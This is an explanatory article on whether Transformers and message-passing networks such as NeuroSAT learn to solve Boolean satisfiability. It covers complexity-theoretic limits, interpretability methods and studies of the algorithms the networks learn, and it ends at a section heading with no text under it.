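# Can Transformers learn to solve Boolean satisfiability and other reasoning tasks, and what algorithms do they learn?

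## Satisfiability, Transformers and how a learned algorithm is identified

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It is the textbook example of a hard computational problem, and programs that solve it, called SAT solvers, are used in software analysis, scheduling and planning. Researchers have also trained neural networks on SAT, most of them Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. SAT suits these experiments because a solver can label as many formulas as the experimenter wants, and the classical algorithms are specific procedures that the experimenter can look for inside the trained network.

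Accuracy alone doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned, which is why it matters to examine the network's internals. A formula with five variables, for example, has only 32 possible assignments. One network might in effect try all 32 while another reasons from clause to clause, and both would have the same accuracy on a test set of such formulas.

### Deciding a formula by hand

A *literal* is a variable, such as x₁, or its negation, not x₁. A *clause* joins literals with OR, so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. A *formula* joins clauses with AND, so it is true only if all of its clauses are true. An *assignment* sets variables to true or false, and it is *partial* if it leaves some of them unset. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true.

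2-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas with two literals per clause, and 3-SAT is the same problem with three. 2-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm.

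The textbook method for 2-SAT turns each clause into two implications. If (a or b) has to hold and a is false, then b must be true, and the other way round. Take the formula (x₁ or x₂)(not x₁ or x₂)(x₁ or not x₂)(not x₁ or not x₂):

| Clause | First implication | Second implication |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ → x₂ | not x₂ → x₁ |
| not x₁ or x₂ | x₁ → x₂ | not x₂ → not x₁ |
| x₁ or not x₂ | not x₁ → not x₂ | x₂ → x₁ |
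| not x₁ or not x₂ | x₁ → not x₂ | x₂ → not x₁ |

If x₁ is true, the second clause gives x₂, and the fourth then gives not x₁, a contradiction. If x₁ is false, the first clause gives x₂, and the third then gives x₁, also a contradiction. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. Both chains of implications are needed to show this. Without the fourth clause, not x₁ still implies x₁, but x₁ no longer implies not x₁, and setting both variables to true satisfies the remaining three clauses.

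In general, a 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable implies its negation and the negation implies the variable. The example shows why such a loop makes the formula unsatisfiable. Conversely, if no variable is in such a loop, we can build a satisfying assignment. We take an unassigned variable, choose whichever of its two literals does not imply its own negation, and set that literal and everything it implies to true. This cannot cause a conflict. If the chosen literal a implied both b and not b, then by the contrapositive of the second implication, b would imply not a. So a would imply not a, which the choice of a excluded. We repeat this until every variable has a value. The literals and the arrows between them form the *implication graph*, and the test only requires finding which literals can reach which others.

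Each arrow is a case of *unit propagation*, the rule that when all but one literal of a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true. With three literals per clause, one false literal does not determine the other two, so a solver eventually has to guess. The DPLL procedure (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) guesses a value for an unassigned variable and applies unit propagation until nothing more follows. If a clause becomes false, it undoes the guess and tries the opposite value. Modern solvers still use this procedure but, among other things, add a new clause after each conflict so that the search does not repeat the same contradiction. The number of guesses is still exponential in the worst case.

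### Random formulas and the ratio that leaks the answer

Most experiments need thousands of formulas, and the easy way to get them is to fix the number of variables and draw three-literal clauses at random. One number then governs nearly everything, the *clause-to-variable ratio*. With few clauses almost every formula is satisfiable, with many almost none is, and in large formulas the change comes abruptly near a ratio of 4.26. The work of a solver peaks around the same place. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, reproduced the pattern for 75 variables with MiniSat, a standard solver: the median number of guesses rose to a maximum near 4.26 and fell off on either side. (2-SAT has a threshold too, at a ratio of 1, but its fast algorithm copes on both sides of it.)

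This can mislead anyone testing a network. A classifier can judge most random formulas away from the threshold correctly without any logical reasoning, by dividing the number of clauses by the number of variables and comparing the result with 4.26. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, every formula at ratio 3.5 was satisfiable, so a program that always prints "satisfiable" would have scored 100 percent there. Drawing all formulas at the threshold balances the labels, but cruder hints may remain, such as an imbalance between how often each variable appears with and without negation.

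*Matched pairs* are the better remedy. Zhang and colleagues started from unsatisfiable formulas with clause-to-variable ratios between 3.5 and 4.0, where most formulas are satisfiable. They then tried up to three small edits in turn (flipping one literal, swapping one variable for another, deleting one clause) and stopped as soon as MiniSat found the result satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have the same variables, and their clause counts differ by at most one, so their ratios are nearly equal. The four-clause formula above and its first three clauses make such a pair. A model that relies on a surface statistic that hardly changes when one literal is changed will give both formulas the same label and get one of them wrong.

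Zhang and colleagues make this visible by scoring pairs of formulas, counting a pair as solved only if both answers are right. The program that always prints "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but solves no pairs. A model that is perfect on satisfiable formulas and right on 60 percent of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 80 percent but solves only 60 percent of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues also treat a high pair score as a sign of solver-like reasoning, which seems too generous. Pair scoring rules out the shortcuts but does not distinguish between correct algorithms; brute-force enumeration, for example, would also solve every pair.

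### What a Transformer does in one pass

A Transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A formula might be written with one token per literal and brackets to mark the clauses. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each position i computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of the key, measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel. The *MLP*, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.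 Both parts add their results to the vectors they read, so later layers can use them. For example, in a 2-SAT formula, attention could move information from the clauses that contain not x₂ to the x₂ of another clause, and the MLP could then combine the two into a longer implication.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes two common Transformer arrangements. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, and the network outputs yes or no at the end. In a decoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the network outputs a new token. A decoder can stop after one token, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", or it can repeatedly append its output to its input and run again, producing thousands of tokens before it answers. These intermediate tokens are called *chain of thought*, or written steps.

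The two modes differ in how many steps they can perform in sequence. A single pass has one sequential step per layer, regardless of the formula's length, while a chain of implications can include every variable.

### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a formal version of this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that on an input of n tokens every number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits. They prove that such a network can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single pass. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes over any number of inputs. The idea of the proof is that these circuits can compute each layer's sums, averages and comparisons in a fixed depth, so a fixed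 number of layers also needs only a fixed depth.

TC⁰ is the first in a chain of nested complexity classes, TC⁰ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP. L holds the problems that a computer can solve with only logarithmic working memory, NL those it can solve with the same memory and the power to guess, and P those it can solve in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so if a fixed Transformer decided it in one pass at every size, TC⁰ would equal NP. 2-SAT is likewise among the hardest problems in NL. This is because, as *Circuits and Backdoors* (2024) explains, a 2-SAT formula is satisfiable exactly when certain paths are absent from its implication graph, and the theorem NL = coNL makes the absence of paths as hard to decide as their presence. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) concludes that multi-layer Transformers cannot solve 2-SAT unless L = NL. The TC⁰ bound gives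 a slightly stronger result, since it only needs TC⁰ and NL to differ.

All of these results depend on the complexity classes being distinct. Almost everyone in the field believes they are, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out even TC⁰ = P. The precision assumption is less of a concern, because a network with a constant number of bits of precision is weaker still, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

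The bigger caveat is that the theorem concerns all input sizes at once, while every experiment on SAT uses formulas of limited size. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a Transformer may solve such problems easily when n is small.

### More written steps or more layers

Theorists have worked out quite precisely how extra computation expands what Transformers can compute. In the table, n is the input length and TC¹ is the counterpart of TC⁰ for circuits whose depth grows like log n.

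| Computation allowed | 2-SAT at every size | 3-SAT at every size |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, fixed number of layers | no, unless TC⁰ = NL | no, unless TC⁰ = NP |
| About log n written steps | no, unless TC⁰ = NL | no, unless TC⁰ = NP |
| Polynomially many written steps | yes | no, unless P = NP |
| One pass, about log n layers, with padding | yes | no, unless TC¹ = NP |

Written steps help because each new token adds another pass through the model and also serves as memory. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that t written steps are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. With polynomially many steps, Transformers recognize exactly the problems in P. The construction uses an idealized attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalized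 form of the normalization used in real Transformers. A quadratic number of steps is enough for reachability in a directed graph, which is the core of the implication method. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T(n) written steps can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that raising the budget from r(n) steps to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always lets Transformers solve additional problems, provided r(n) is at least n. The proof uses a classical theorem about running time and does not identify natural problems that need the extra steps, so it does not establish a minimum number of steps for 2-SAT. For 3-SAT, the number of steps must grow exponentially in the worst case if, as most suspect, no subexponential algorithm exists.

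Extra layers are a more efficient route for 2-SAT. The network can keep a table with an entry for every pair of literals (i, j), initially marked if the graph has an arrow from i to j. In each round it marks (i, j) if there is some k for which (i, k) and (k, j) are already marked. Each round doubles the length of the chains the table covers, so ten rounds cover chains of up to 1,024 arrows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a *looped* Transformer, one that applies the same layers repeatedly, can do this for a graph of n vertices with about log₂ n repetitions of a two-layer block, using n³ blank padding tokens as working space. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) extends the result to every problem in NL, including 2-SAT. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that looping also has a limit, since a block looped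 r times can compute no more than circuits whose depth grows in proportion to r.

The doubling trick also quantifies the caveat about small inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 vertices, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. An implication graph has two vertices per variable, so 32 layers would handle 64 variables, with further layers needed to build the graph from the clauses. It is therefore risky to attribute a deep model's failure on small formulas to the TC⁰ limit. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* treats the rapid decline of Transformers on deeper reasoning tasks as consistent with the complexity results. That may be right, but performance would also decline if training had missed a good solution.

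### Represented, learned, used

Theorems like these prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Even if a trained model scores well, it may run a different algorithm from the one in the proof. People often infer one of these claims from another.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, looked both at what a Transformer can represent and at what training finds. They constructed a Transformer that decides every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size by writing out a backtracking search. Transformers that they trained on such written searches did well on formulas with as many variables as those in training, even when the formulas came from a different distribution, but struggled with numbers of variables absent from training. (The constructed network has a size limit of its own, because small errors in softmax attention build up on larger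 formulas.)

Merrill and Sabharwal compared theory with training on a simpler task, tracking the running product of a sequence of permutations, which also needs depth proportional to log n. They trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recorded, for each depth, the furthest position n at which the best training run still reached 95 percent accuracy. The fit was d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers, so each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers. The construction in their proof uses 4 layers per doubling, or 8 when the layers share weights. They conclude that the models learned a comparable construction. The fit is good evidence that Transformers can learn the task at roughly the predicted depth, but much weaker evidence of which algorithm they learned, since any other algorithm with a similar depth requirement would fit the same line.

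Identifying the mechanism requires examining the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen quantity, such as whether x₁ implies x₂, from the activations at some layer. The researcher runs the trained model on many formulas, records these activations, and fits the probe to them. If the probe does well on new formulas, the activations carry that information.

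A model's activations may carry a quantity that the model never uses. A network that copies its input forward preserves all the information in the formula, and a strong enough probe could work out the implications itself. The quantity might also correlate with something else that the model does use. On random formulas, for example, a probe for satisfiability could succeed by reading only the clause-to-variable ratio. In both cases, the probe would be accurate but the account of the algorithm inferred from it would be false.

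*Causal interventions* test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing the activation and observing the output. Researchers can delete the activation or use activation patching, which replaces it with its value from a run on a different formula. Matched pairs are convenient for patching. If copying a few activation values from the satisfiable run into the unsatisfiable one flips the answer, those values matter to the decision, but what they encode is still unknown. A crude deletion can also ruin the output merely because later layers receive inputs unlike any they met in training. An intervention is most convincing when its result matches a prediction made in advance from the proposed algorithm, such as which formulas' answers should change, and which should not, when "x₁ implies x₂" is replaced with "x₁ implies not x₂".

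Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, combine the two kinds of test in a set of axioms, which they apply to a small Transformer trained on 2-SAT. They write the proposed algorithm as a program with as many stages as the model. One map translates the model's activations into the program's symbols, much like a probe, and another translates the symbols back into activations. Two of the axioms test whether the symbols read from the model match those the program computes. The other two test whether the final answer stays the same when parts of the model are replaced with the corresponding parts of the program. One axiom in each pair covers single stages, and the other covers all the stages up to a given point, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the ten combined could be wrong on up to half of them.

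Palumbo and colleagues argue that earlier frameworks tended to compare outputs after an intervention without directly checking the intermediate steps. They consider their own axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The error rates also hold only for the kind of formula on which they were measured, so an account that fits a model almost perfectly on formulas with five variables does not show how the same model behaves on formulas with fifty.

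## NeuroSAT: a message-passing network trained on yes-or-no answers

NeuroSAT is a neural network that learned to find satisfying assignments from problems labelled only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Much of the later work on neural SAT solving builds on it. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built it as a *message-passing network*, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018). NeuroSAT predates most attempts to train Transformers on SAT, and researchers have since proposed several accounts of the algorithm it learned.

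### The graph and one round of messages

The graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. An edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, and a second kind of edge joins each literal to its negation. Each node holds a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with one learned vector and all clauses with another, so at first only the edges distinguish one literal from another.

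In the first half of each round, a small MLP turns each literal's vector into a message, and each clause sums the messages from its literals and updates its own vector. In the second half, another MLP turns the new clause vectors into messages. Each literal sums the messages from its clauses, combines the sum with the current vector of its negation, and updates its own vector. The updates use an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit that carries a memory from round to round. In the formula (x₁ or x₂)(not x₁ or x₂), x₂ receives two clause messages per round, x₁ and not x₁ receive one each, and not x₂ receives none, so the vectors of x₂ and not x₂ can differ after a single round.

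Every round uses the same weights, which don't depend on the size of the formula. A user can therefore run the trained network on larger formulas and for more rounds than in training, as with a looped Transformer. By design, the network's answer also stays the same if someone renames the variables, reorders the clauses or swaps a variable with its negation throughout the formula, since none of these changes affects whether the formula is satisfiable.

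After the last round, a third MLP turns each literal's vector into one number, its *vote*. The network averages the votes and predicts "satisfiable" if the average is positive. Training only pushes this average towards the correct label.

### Pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable. To make each pair, they added random clauses, with slightly more than four literals on average, until MiniSat found the formula unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause to get the satisfiable partner. This works because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, so negating one makes the clause true. With 40 variables, such a formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences, and its partner differs in only one of them.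 An LSTM that took the clauses as input without the graph could not get above 50 percent accuracy, even on its own training set.

NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running 26 rounds on each. On new formulas with 40 variables, its accuracy was 85 percent overall, 96 percent on unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent on satisfiable ones. These figures imply that it classified both formulas correctly in between 69 and 73 percent of pairs.

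The votes explain why the errors are so lopsided. On an unsatisfiable formula, nearly all literals keep voting weakly for "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs. A satisfiable formula starts the same way, but then a few scattered literals change their votes, and a few rounds later nearly all literals switch to strong votes for "satisfiable" and stop changing. Selsam and colleagues infer that the network searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one. An answer of "unsatisfiable" then means only that the search has not succeeded yet, and it comes with no proof.

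### Reading the assignment out of the vectors

If this is right, the assignment should be somewhere in the activations. Selsam and colleagues looked for it by sorting the final literal vectors into two clusters with k-means. For each variable, they checked which cluster fit the literal and which fit its negation. They then tried two assignments, one treating the first cluster as "true" and the other treating the second as "true". For 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, one of the two assignments satisfied every clause. That is almost all of the 73 percent that the network had classified correctly.

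This is much better evidence than an ordinary probe would give, because k-means is not trained on assignments and does not use the clauses. It produces two candidates out of about a trillion possible assignments, and anyone can check them against the formula. So the network itself must have done the search.

In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) tested how much the voting layer adds by removing it and classifying formulas only by how cleanly the literal vectors split into two clusters, with a threshold fitted on the training set. Accuracy remained 85 percent. The clusters therefore carry about as much information about satisfiability as the votes do, although this doesn't prove that the voting layer works by measuring the clusters.

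Running NeuroSAT for more rounds lets it solve formulas much larger than those it was trained on. It solved under 10 percent of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, and 25 percent with four times as many rounds. Selsam and colleagues also encoded graph problems as SAT, such as colouring a graph or finding a clique (a set of nodes all connected to each other). After 512 rounds, they could decode solutions for 85 percent of the 4,888 satisfiable cases. The graphs had only about ten nodes, but the formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas in the main test.

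NeuroSAT's search depends on its training pairs as well as its design, since the same architecture can learn a very different procedure from different data. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network, NeuroUNSAT, on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small planted contradictions. It reached 100 percent accuracy on its test set by detecting the contradictions, and its strong votes were for "unsatisfiable" instead of "satisfiable". The researchers suspect that it memorized the three patterns.

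### Support

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that NeuroSAT reaches the assignment found in its final vectors by keeping a current assignment and tracking *support*, a quantity that designers of SAT heuristics also use. A literal supports a clause if it is the only true literal in that clause. A variable's support is the number of clauses that its true literal supports, which is the number of true clauses that would become false if the variable's value changed.

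Take three clauses, with all four variables set to true:

| Clause | Values of its literals | Supporting literal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | true, false, false | x₁ |
| x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄ | true, false, false | x₁ |
| x₂ or x₃ or not x₄ | true, true, false | none |

Here x₁ has support 2, because setting it to false would break the first two clauses. The other variables have support 0, so x₂ can be set to false without breaking any clause. The first two clauses then each have a second true literal, and the support of x₁ falls to 0. The third clause now depends on x₃ alone, so the support of x₃ rises to 1. Support therefore has to be recomputed as the assignment changes, and a network that tracks it must hold an assignment in memory.

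Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on random 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and found that two directions accounted for about 98 percent of the variation. Along the first, most literals lay on the opposite side of zero from their negations, so the sign gives the current assignment. The distance from zero grew with support. On satisfiable formulas with ratios from 3.75 to 4.25, the band for support 1 contained 76 percent of the variables with that support, and the band for support 3 contained 92 percent of those with support 3, although neighbouring bands overlapped. Clause vectors also carried the information, and on the same formulas 89 percent of clauses with a single true literal fell on the expected side of zero.

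From this, Shoham and colleagues wrote a textbook version of NeuroSAT. In the first round, it gives each variable the value that makes most of its occurrences true, and the network's first assignment matched this majority rule exactly. This makes sense because, after one round on a 3-SAT formula, a literal's vector can reflect only how many clauses contain the literal. The support values form over roughly the first 30 rounds. After that, the network changes fewer than two variables per round on average, mostly ones with low support. Shoham and colleagues compare this last phase to WalkSAT, a classical local search that repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables. They make no claim about what governs the first 30 rounds, when tens of variables change in each round.

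The evidence for support comes mainly from an unusually simple probe. The finding that variables near zero are the ones that flip is weak evidence, because if the sign along one direction is the assignment, a variable has to pass near zero to change its value. The link between distance from zero and support is more informative. The encoding was also worse in failed runs. In those that ended close to a solution, the band for support 1 contained 60 percent of the variables that belonged in it, compared with 43 percent in those that ended far away. Shoham and colleagues take this to suggest that support is necessary, but a poor encoding could equally result from a search that went wrong for another reason.

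They came closest to a causal test by changing the formula. They took a satisfiable formula with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, picked three variables that each have the same value in every solution, and added one clause that those values make false. The network moved these three variables into the region of support 0, as expected if it treats them as candidates for flipping. When they chose three variables that could take either value, nothing similar happened. They checked 100 such plots by eye. Because this test intervenes on the input, it shows that the representation responds in the right way, but not that later rounds depend on it. A direct test would keep the formula fixed, push one literal's vector towards zero in the middle of a run, and check whether that variable then flips more often.

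Shoham and colleagues also trained a much smaller network to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors. In their detailed results, it found a satisfying assignment for 16 percent of random formulas at ratio 4.25, compared with 43 percent for NeuroSAT, although they describe the two networks' performance as identical. The smaller network copied a compressed form of the whole vector, so we can't tell from it how much support contributes.

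### Semidefinite relaxation and belief propagation

Hůla and colleagues compare NeuroSAT with two other classical methods. *Semidefinite relaxation* is a way of approaching MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Each variable xᵢ becomes a number yᵢ that is either 1 or −1, and an extra number y₀ stands for "true", so that xᵢ is true when yᵢ = y₀. The clause (x₁ or x₂) then has the value

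1 − ¼(1 − y₀y₁)(1 − y₀y₂) = ¾ + ¼(y₀y₁ + y₀y₂ − y₁y₂),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The right-hand side contains only products of two numbers. The relaxation replaces every number with a vector of length 1 and every product with an inner product, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A solver can now turn the vectors gradually to increase the sum over all clauses. At the end it sets xᵢ to true if its vector points roughly the same way as y₀.

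In a successful run this produces two clusters of vectors, much like NeuroSAT's. To check the similarity, Hůla and colleagues computed this sum from NeuroSAT's literal vectors after each round on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. The sum increased over the rounds but ended below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Most of the gap closed when they optimized further, starting from NeuroSAT's final vectors, and the largest changes involved the vector for "true", which they had to estimate.

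This is only a resemblance, and it does little to distinguish one algorithm from another. When every vector is either y₀ or its opposite, the sum is the number of satisfied clauses, so any method that gradually satisfies more clauses would raise it, including WalkSAT.

*Belief propagation* estimates each variable's *marginal*, the fraction of satisfying assignments in which it is true. For the single clause (x₁ or x₂), three of the four assignments are satisfying and x₁ is true in two of them, so its marginal is 2/3. The algorithm sends numbers along the edges of the formula's graph. A variable sends each of its clauses an estimate of how likely it is to be true, based only on its other clauses. A clause sends each of its variables an estimate of how likely the clause is to hold for each value of that variable. The results are exact if the graph has no loops, and approximate otherwise. A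 solver can use *decimation* to get an assignment: it fixes the variables with marginals closest to 0 or 1, simplifies the formula and starts again.

Hůla and colleagues applied decimation to a simplified NeuroSAT, fixing variables whose vectors lay close to the average vector for "true" or "false". On satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, one run solved 80 percent. Taking the best result from 32 random starting points raised this to 89.1 percent, and using 16 starting points followed by decimation raised it to 94 percent. The distances evidently help identify which variables are safe to fix, but the same would hold for any solver with informative confidence levels. Belief propagation solved only 42 percent of these formulas, so NeuroSAT is not just a copy of it. Hůla and colleagues say the precise mechanism needs more research.

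*NSNet* (2022) instead builds belief propagation into a network. With vectors of length 1 and suitable weights, its update rule is exactly belief propagation, and training can then improve on it. The network can therefore represent the algorithm, but its trained weights may not implement it. NSNet's design is also no evidence of how NeuroSAT works.

### Comparisons with classical algorithms

*NSNet* also compares the methods on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold. Both networks trained on marginals from formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The first two columns below give the percentage of formulas solved by rounding the marginals after ten rounds. For the last column, Sparrow, a classical local search, starts from the rounded values and tries at most 100 assignments per formula.

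| Method | 10 to 40 variables | 40 to 200 variables | 40 to 200 variables, with Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's default start | – | – | 11.5 |
| Belief propagation | 51.4 | 7.2 | 35.3 |
| NeuroSAT | 48.6 | 3.2 | 29.0 |
| *NSNet* | 63.5 | 12.1 | 37.2 |

NeuroSAT did worse than belief propagation in every column. The network with belief propagation built in did better, but its lead shrank to about two points once local search took over. Across all the formula types and sizes in the study, belief propagation did best at 100 rounds, while both networks did best at 500.

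NeuroSAT does well on formulas much larger than those it was trained on when they are less constrained. In experiments by Shoham and colleagues, it was trained on formulas with at most 40 variables and tested on random formulas with at least 500. It solved all of them up to ratio 3.8, 67 percent at 4.0 and 43 percent at 4.25. At ratio 4.1 it took fewer iterations than WalkSAT, but this doesn't mean it ran faster, because a NeuroSAT round updates every node in the graph while a WalkSAT step flips one variable. A version of WalkSAT that preferentially flips variables with support 0 or 1 converged about 1.5 times faster than the ordinary one, so support is a useful heuristic whether or not NeuroSAT relies on it.

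NeuroSAT is still not a practical solver. Selsam and colleagues call it vastly less reliable than the state of the art and see no obvious path to beating existing solvers, which handle some practical problems with millions of variables.

### Formulas that message passing cannot tell apart

Some failures follow from the architecture, whatever the training. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a small example with three variables. The first formula is

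(x₁ or not x₃)(not x₁ or x₃)(x₁ or x₂)(not x₁ or not x₂)(x₂ or x₃)(not x₂ or not x₃).

Its clauses require x₁ to equal x₃ and x₂ to differ from both, so setting x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false satisfies it. The second formula replaces the last two clauses with (x₂ or not x₃)(not x₂ or x₃), which require x₂ to equal x₃. Because x₁ must still equal x₃ and differ from x₂, the second formula is unsatisfiable.

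In both formulas, every clause has two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. NeuroSAT starts all literals with the same vector, so every clause receives the same sum of messages, and then every literal does too. After any given number of rounds, every literal in both formulas has the same vector. The network must therefore give both formulas the same answer, although the implication method for 2-SAT easily distinguishes them.

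The general tool behind this argument is the *Weisfeiler-Leman test*. It gives all nodes of the same kind one colour, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two nodes end up with the same colour, no standard message-passing network can give them different vectors. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that 3-SAT remains NP-complete when every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. The test cannot distinguish between any two such formulas with the same number of variables.

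Stronger versions of the test colour groups of n nodes at once, and some networks match their power. Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that these tests and networks also fail. For every n, they construct a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula that the test on groups of n nodes cannot tell apart, with a number of variables proportional to n. Each formula encodes the problem of choosing a direction for every edge of a graph so that each node has an even number of outgoing edges. This is possible exactly when the number of edges is even. The unsatisfiable version changes the parity by making one edge count in both directions, but every small part of it still matches a part of the satisfiable version. Fixing some variables first, as a search procedure would, does not remove the problem.

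These results do not follow from the hardness of SAT, because SAT remains NP-complete for formulas with planar graphs, and the test on groups of four nodes separates any two different formulas of that kind. The results also depend on identical starting vectors. The random starting vectors used by Hůla and colleagues break the tie in the small example, but that alone does not give the network a method for finding the answer.

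Peltonen and Wattenhofer then measured how often this limit matters. If two literals get the same colour, a network has to assign them the same value. They took satisfiable formulas, added clauses that enforce this, and used a solver to check whether a solution remained. For random 3-SAT, about three rounds of recolouring were almost always enough for one to remain, even with 5,000 variables. Of 448 formulas from the International SAT Competition, many of them from industrial applications, only 234 still had a solution. A formula must pass this check for a network to solve it, but passing doesn't guarantee success. Because random 3-SAT formulas almost always pass, most of NeuroSAT's failures on them must have some other cause.

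### Bottlenecks and curvature

One candidate is *oversquashing*, the loss of information when a fixed-size vector has to summarize a rapidly growing neighbourhood. In random 3-SAT near the threshold, a literal appears in about 6.4 clauses on average. Its vector contains information from about 13 other literals after one round and more than 150 after two.

Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, connects this to the *curvature* of the graph, a number for each edge that is strongly negative where the edge is a bottleneck between two neighbourhoods. Consider an edge between a literal that appears in d clauses and a clause with k literals, where both numbers are at least 2. If no short loop passes through the edge, its curvature is

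2/d + 2/k − 2.

For a 3-SAT literal that appears in seven clauses, this is about −1.05. As the clause-to-variable ratio grows, so does d, and Skenderi proves that the curvature tends to 2/k − 2. Topping and colleagues had already proved that a node's vector becomes almost insensitive to distant nodes around edges with sufficiently negative curvature. Skenderi concludes that message-passing solvers have difficulty learning, in addition to the usual difficulty of SAT.

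The argument is strongest for long clauses. For 3-SAT the limit is −4/3, well above −2, near which the theorem is strongest. The proof also uses a graph without edges between literals and their negations, whereas NeuroSAT's graph includes these edges.

In Skenderi's experiments on random 3-SAT with 256 variables, NeuroSAT's success rate fell as the average curvature became more negative. But curvature depends on the clause-to-variable ratio, which also makes formulas hard for every solver, so this correlation doesn't show which one caused the failures. Average curvature did predict errors across datasets better than the average ratio, and test formulas became much easier after Skenderi rewired their graphs to make the curvature less negative. However, an edge in this graph records that a literal belongs to a clause, so a rewired graph may encode a logically easier formula.

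### Early steps towards attention

Attention lets any two positions exchange information in one layer, which avoids long routes through the graph. Feng Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed a Transformer for MAX-SAT that produces a whole assignment at once. It uses attention between literals and clauses and among nodes of the same kind. Zhengyuan Shi and colleagues (2022), in *SATformer*, kept a graph network to compute clause vectors and added a Transformer to relate the clauses to one another. They trained it on the yes-or-no label and on which clauses of an unsatisfiable formula form a minimal contradiction.

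Both designs still receive the formula as a graph. A Transformer that reads the formula as a sequence of tokens starts with a different vector for each variable, so it avoids the symmetry that makes NeuroSAT fail on the six-clause pair. But it has to learn from data that variable names and clause order do not matter.

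## A two-layer Transformer that decides small 2-SAT formulas by enumeration

A Transformer that receives a formula as a sequence of tokens also has to work out which literals belong together. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) analyzed the inner workings of a two-layer Transformer that does this for small 2-SAT formulas. They found that it tries out assignments instead of following chains of implications. The four axioms described earlier are from a later version of the study, which Palumbo and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. That version uses the 2-SAT model as one of its two test cases.

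Every formula in the study has at most five variables and ten clauses, so the model can't infer satisfiability from the number of clauses. The dataset contains two million formulas, half of them satisfiable, and the trained model classified 99.76 percent of the test formulas correctly. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because five variables allow 40 different clauses on two distinct variables, and there are about 848 million ways to choose ten of them, ignoring their order.

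### Collecting the clauses

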